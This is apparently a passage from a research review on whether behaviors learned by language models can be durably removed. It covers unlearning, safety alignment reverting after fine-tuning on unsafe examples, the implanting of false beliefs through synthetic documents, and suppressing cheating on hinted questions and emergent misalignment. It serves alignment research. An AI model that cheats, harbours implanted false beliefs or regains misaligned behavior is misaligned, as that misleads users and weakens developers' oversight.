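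Better learning can also make unlearning easier. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) found that networks that had gone through grokking could forget chosen examples more successfully than networks that had not. Its explanation is that a grokked network has separate modules and each example uses only some of them, so training the network to forget one example interferes less with the others. This finding concerns selective forgetting and doesn't show that the general rule would be easy to remove, but it is evidence against assuming that a better-learned solution must be harder to edit.

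### Suppression and erasure

The gap between answering a question and completing a biography suggests that unlearning may hide knowledge without erasing it. To separate hiding from erasing, Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of these expansion rules, and measured whether the models still used the omitted rules and whether they still understood them.

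At first, about half of the rules in the models' output were ones deleted from the fine-tuning data, but this share soon fell to nearly zero. When a deleted rule appeared in the input, though, the models still treated it as equivalent to the retained rules and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

Cutting the learning rate to a third made suppression take about three times as long and the loss of understanding about nine times as long. After t steps at learning rate η, a steady push moves a weight by an amount proportional to ηt, while random fluctuations move it by roughly η√t. Luo and colleagues therefore attribute suppression to a consistent gradient and the later loss of understanding to accumulated noise. When they changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing against rules the model had already suppressed,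 the understanding still decayed on the same schedule.

A model trained on English and French behaved similarly. When it was fine-tuned on English alone, it almost stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered French immediately if French text was reintroduced before that deterioration, but relearning was much harder afterwards. Two larger code-writing models showed a similar delay only in some cases.

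Ease of return is therefore a useful measure of what remains inside a model, but not of redundancy, which the experiment didn't test. A single intact pathway behind a suppressed output would be enough for the behavior to return quickly. How long suppression takes can also depend on the fine-tuning data. With three rules retained for each symbol, suppression took about 1.7 times as long for each step up the grammar's hierarchy. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because individual tokens carry less information about the higher levels, so the data provide a weaker signal against the deleted rules.

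Other work on unlearning has found changes concentrated near the output. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a model's internal activity remained very similar through the first two thirds of its layers and diverged sharply only after that. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to hide knowledge instead of removing it, much like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. It also recommends a stricter test of what remains, in which researchers retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and then ask about others. If those return too, the model must have retained them, because they weren't in the retraining data.

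### How deep does unlearning go?

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, look for hidden knowledge without retraining. They use a full model that learned everything, a reference model that never saw the facts in question, and a model that has supposedly unlearned them. They run the full model on a question but replace its stream at one layer with the unlearned model's. If the replacement still contains the fact, the full model's later layers can use it and the right answer stays probable.

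They then do the same with the reference model, which gives the loss to expect if the fact is absent. The share erased at a layer is

loss with the unlearned model's activity / loss with the reference model's activity,

limited to between 0 and 1. In one example, the losses at layer 13 were 0.30 and 1.30, so the unlearning had erased only about 23% of the usable information there. A weighted average over the layers gives the Unlearning Depth Score.

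Lee and colleagues compared 30 models trained on a set of facts about invented authors with 30 that weren't. The model trained on the facts had the lower score in about 97% of pairs. They also applied the score to 150 models produced by eight unlearning methods. One model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on questions about names, book titles and other details. The training had hardly touched most of the knowledge, which agrees with the exception that Krishnan and colleagues found.

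After one pass of retraining on the forgotten facts, many models could produce them again, while their depth scores stayed fairly stable. Lee and colleagues infer that the score can predict whether unlearning will last. The score's stability is encouraging, but a direct test would check whether models with higher scores took longer to relearn.

A low score also doesn't indicate redundancy, because the method measures how much knowledge remains at each depth, not how many ways the model has of using it. Replacing the whole stream at the relevant positions replaces what every pathway has written there, so the result would be the same whether one component had supplied the fact or ten had supplied copies of it.

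### Returning to pretrained behavior

If more training makes a behavior more durable, what a model learned in pretraining should be harder to undo than what it learned in a brief fine-tuning stage. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models do tend to revert to their pretrained behavior, a tendency they called elasticity. They compared it to springs connected in series, where the stiffest spring stretches least. In their theory, further training changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset by an amount inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the pretraining set were 1,000 times as large as the safety set, further training would degrade the model's fit to the safety set about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining set.

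The reversion experiments used Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, two older models. Copies of each were fine-tuned first on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Copies with more safety training started out safer, but the unsafe examples made their safety fall faster and end up lower. An experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

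At the scale of fine-tuning, more practice seemed to make a behavior less durable. This may not conflict with the results on fact frequency, because the experiments measured different things. In the biography experiment, answers to questions also collapsed, whether people had appeared often or rarely in training, and the benefit of frequency appeared only in a second test. Ji and colleagues scored only the models' output, so they couldn't tell whether the copies with more safety training had retained more of it internally.

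The fast initial fall may also have a simpler cause than elasticity. Under cross-entropy loss, a model that gives the unsafe answer a 1% chance gets about twice as large a gradient toward it as a model that gives it a 50% chance. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a later paper on the same theory, found that examples with large gradients, which differ most from the safe model's outputs, cause the most reversion. This helps explain the speed of the fall, but not why the copies with more safety training ended up less safe.

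Ji and colleagues didn't measure redundancy either. Pretrained behavior might return because it has many pathways, because fine-tuning only suppressed it, or because the new examples resemble the pretraining text. Their theory is about how well a model compresses each dataset, and it would make the same prediction in all three cases.

### Beliefs that withstand argument

A disposition may also seem entrenched because the model generates arguments for it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared prompting, direct edits to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

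Researchers called a belief deep if the model used it in related tasks, kept it when challenged and represented it internally as it represents true statements. Fine-tuning on documents usually produced the deepest beliefs. Models trained this way often kept a false belief after being told that they had been trained on something false, and through four rounds of debate with another model. Models given the false claims in a prompt used them in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) obtained stronger beliefs by training models to accept facts supplied in the prompt, but these beliefs were still less resistant to repeated challenges than those from document training.

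Beliefs trained with the same number of documents were not equally firm. Plausible claims about recent events held up well, while the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was much more fragile. A model trained on that claim would use it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. So a belief's firmness depends on how well it fits with everything else the model has learned, as well as on the number of documents.

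Slocum and colleagues tested beliefs with arguments and further reasoning, neither of which changes the weights. A belief that survives a debate might disappear after a few corrective training examples. Their tests of internal representations didn't count pathways. Implanted beliefs would be well suited to comparing redundancy with resistance to training, since researchers can choose the claim and the number of documents, then measure both the minimal joint cut and the amount of training needed to reverse the belief.

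### Removing misbehavior so that it stays away

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured durability under further training more directly. They trained models to misbehave, suppressed the misbehavior, and then tried to bring it back. One model cheated on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint toward a wrong answer. Another had been trained on insecure code and gave harmful answers to many unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

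They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and a new method called PEARL. In PEARL, the model has to continue from partway through its own earlier bad answers and earns a reward for recovering. The table gives the cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B, which was 70.3% before suppression. A question counts as cheating if the model answered it correctly without the hint but gave the wrong answer the hint suggested when shown the hint.

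| Method | Right after suppression | After 2,000 examples of cheating | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

In the model with emergent misalignment, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduced harmful answers to similar rates, 3.8% and 3.2%. After further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, those rates rose to 14.8% and 6.3%, while the rate after PEARL stayed below 2%. Two methods with nearly the same immediate effect can therefore differ greatly in how well that effect survives further training. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning against cheating held up better than PEARL after training on 2,000 examples of cheating.

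This experiment measures durability in the way a test of the hypothesis requires, but He and colleagues didn't measure redundancy. PEARL may have produced more pathways for good behavior, or it may have made one mechanism work at more points in an answer. Comparing the minimal joint cuts after PEARL and after reinforcement learning, at matched margins, would help distinguish these explanations.

The results also don't settle whether broad misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment. Unrelated reasoning examples brought back some of the cheating but had little effect on emergent misalignment. But the two behaviors came from different training data and had different scores, and the comparison shows how well their suppression lasted, not how well the original behaviors lasted. A cleaner test would use the same harmful examples to train one model to misbehave everywhere and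 another to misbehave in only one domain, then compare how much further training each behavior withstands.

Broad misbehavior might be easier for training to reach and keep than narrow misbehavior, because a general tendency could use one internal change in every context, while a narrow one also needs a way to recognize when it applies. But the breadth of a disposition is a poor guide to how many redundant pathways it has. One shared component could produce harmful answers to thousands of questions, and ablating it would stop them all.

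### Redundancy as an audit signal

Redundancy would be useful in an audit only if it predicted durability better than simpler measurements such as the margin. A large margin is the most obvious source of false positives, because a behavior that survives many ablations due to its margin might still be undone by a small amount of training.

Shared machinery can also make a behavior look more redundant than it is. If a model has ten ways to recognize a dangerous request but only one later component that turns recognition into refusal, an incomplete search could easily miss that component, while training could change it alone. A search gives only an upper bound on the minimal joint cut, so this kind of miss always overstates redundancy.

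A behavior with low redundancy can also be hard to train away. The true/false judgments that Ahmad and colleagues studied relied heavily on one or two neurons, but many kinds of further training probably reward telling true statements from false ones. If training damaged those neurons, the same data would push the model to restore their function. A disposition can also last through long training simply because nothing in the data pushes against it. Durability depends on the later training as well as on the model, so it can't be determined from a count of pathways in the original model alone.

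Searching for joint cuts also takes a lot of computation. Testing every set of four components in a network with 1,000 would take about 41 billion ablations. A step-by-step search needs only 3,994 to choose four, but it works badly when there are true spares, because if removing any one component leaves the behavior intact, the first round doesn't show where to start. An audit would also have to repeat the search for each disposition and each model.

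An estimate that takes less compute might help. *Shannon observables* (2025) calculates how much the information in a network depends on each neuron, a quantity it calls vulnerability. In a classifier of handwritten digits, redundancy generally rose and vulnerability fell during training, and a neuron's vulnerability predicted how much accuracy the network lost without it. This validates the estimate against ablation, but researchers would also have to validate it against further training before using it to judge entrenchment.

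It is also hard to decide which behavior an ablation should target. A disposition such as honesty covers many situations, but an experiment can test only a finite set of prompts. The main test of emergent misalignment by He and colleagues used eight prompts with 100 answers each, and they checked the results on 48 other prompts. The inverse-cube model passed one test of belief and failed another, and the models trained on biographies lost answers that they could still give in a different format. So a joint ablation that stops a model from answering questions about a fact may disable only the route it uses to answer questions and leave other routes to the fact intact.

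### Timing the loss and the return

Researchers could instead fine-tune a copy of the model against the disposition, which measures durability directly and avoids the search for pathways. They would record how many examples it takes to reduce the behavior to a chosen level, then how many it takes to bring it back. They would compare the number needed to restore the behavior with the number needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it.

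Suppose a new model needs 1,000 examples to learn either behavior. Behavior A disappears after 200 corrective examples and returns after 20 retraining examples, while behavior B disappears after 1,000 and returns after 900. B is harder to suppress, but A returns with 98% fewer examples than a new model needs, compared with 10% fewer for B. Training probably erased most of B and only hid A. An audit that stopped when each behavior disappeared would wrongly rank B as more resistant to training.

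The test should also include unrelated training, as He and colleagues did, because developers often continue to train a model for other purposes. Retraining on some of the original examples and testing on the rest, as *Erase or Hide?* recommends, would help distinguish recovery from new learning. Using more than one learning rate would also help, because suppression and erasure respond differently to the learning rate.

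Fine-tuning also has limits as a test. It measures a disposition's resistance to one set of examples and one training method, and a better method might remove the behavior much faster. Someone must first identify the disposition and write suitable training data. Like ablation, fine-tuning can test only the situations that researchers thought to include.

For now, the time fine-tuning takes to remove a behavior is a better measure of entrenchment than redundancy, because using it requires no assumption about how redundancy and entrenchment are related. Redundancy might still be useful if it predicted results that a short fine-tuning test missed. To test this, researchers could choose several dozen behaviors with similar margins in one model, estimate the minimal joint cut for each, and train a separate copy of the model against each behavior, using the same method and comparable data. If behaviors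 with larger cuts took longer to remove or returned sooner, even after accounting for how much the model had originally been trained on them, counting pathways would give an auditor information that the margin and the amount of training do not.
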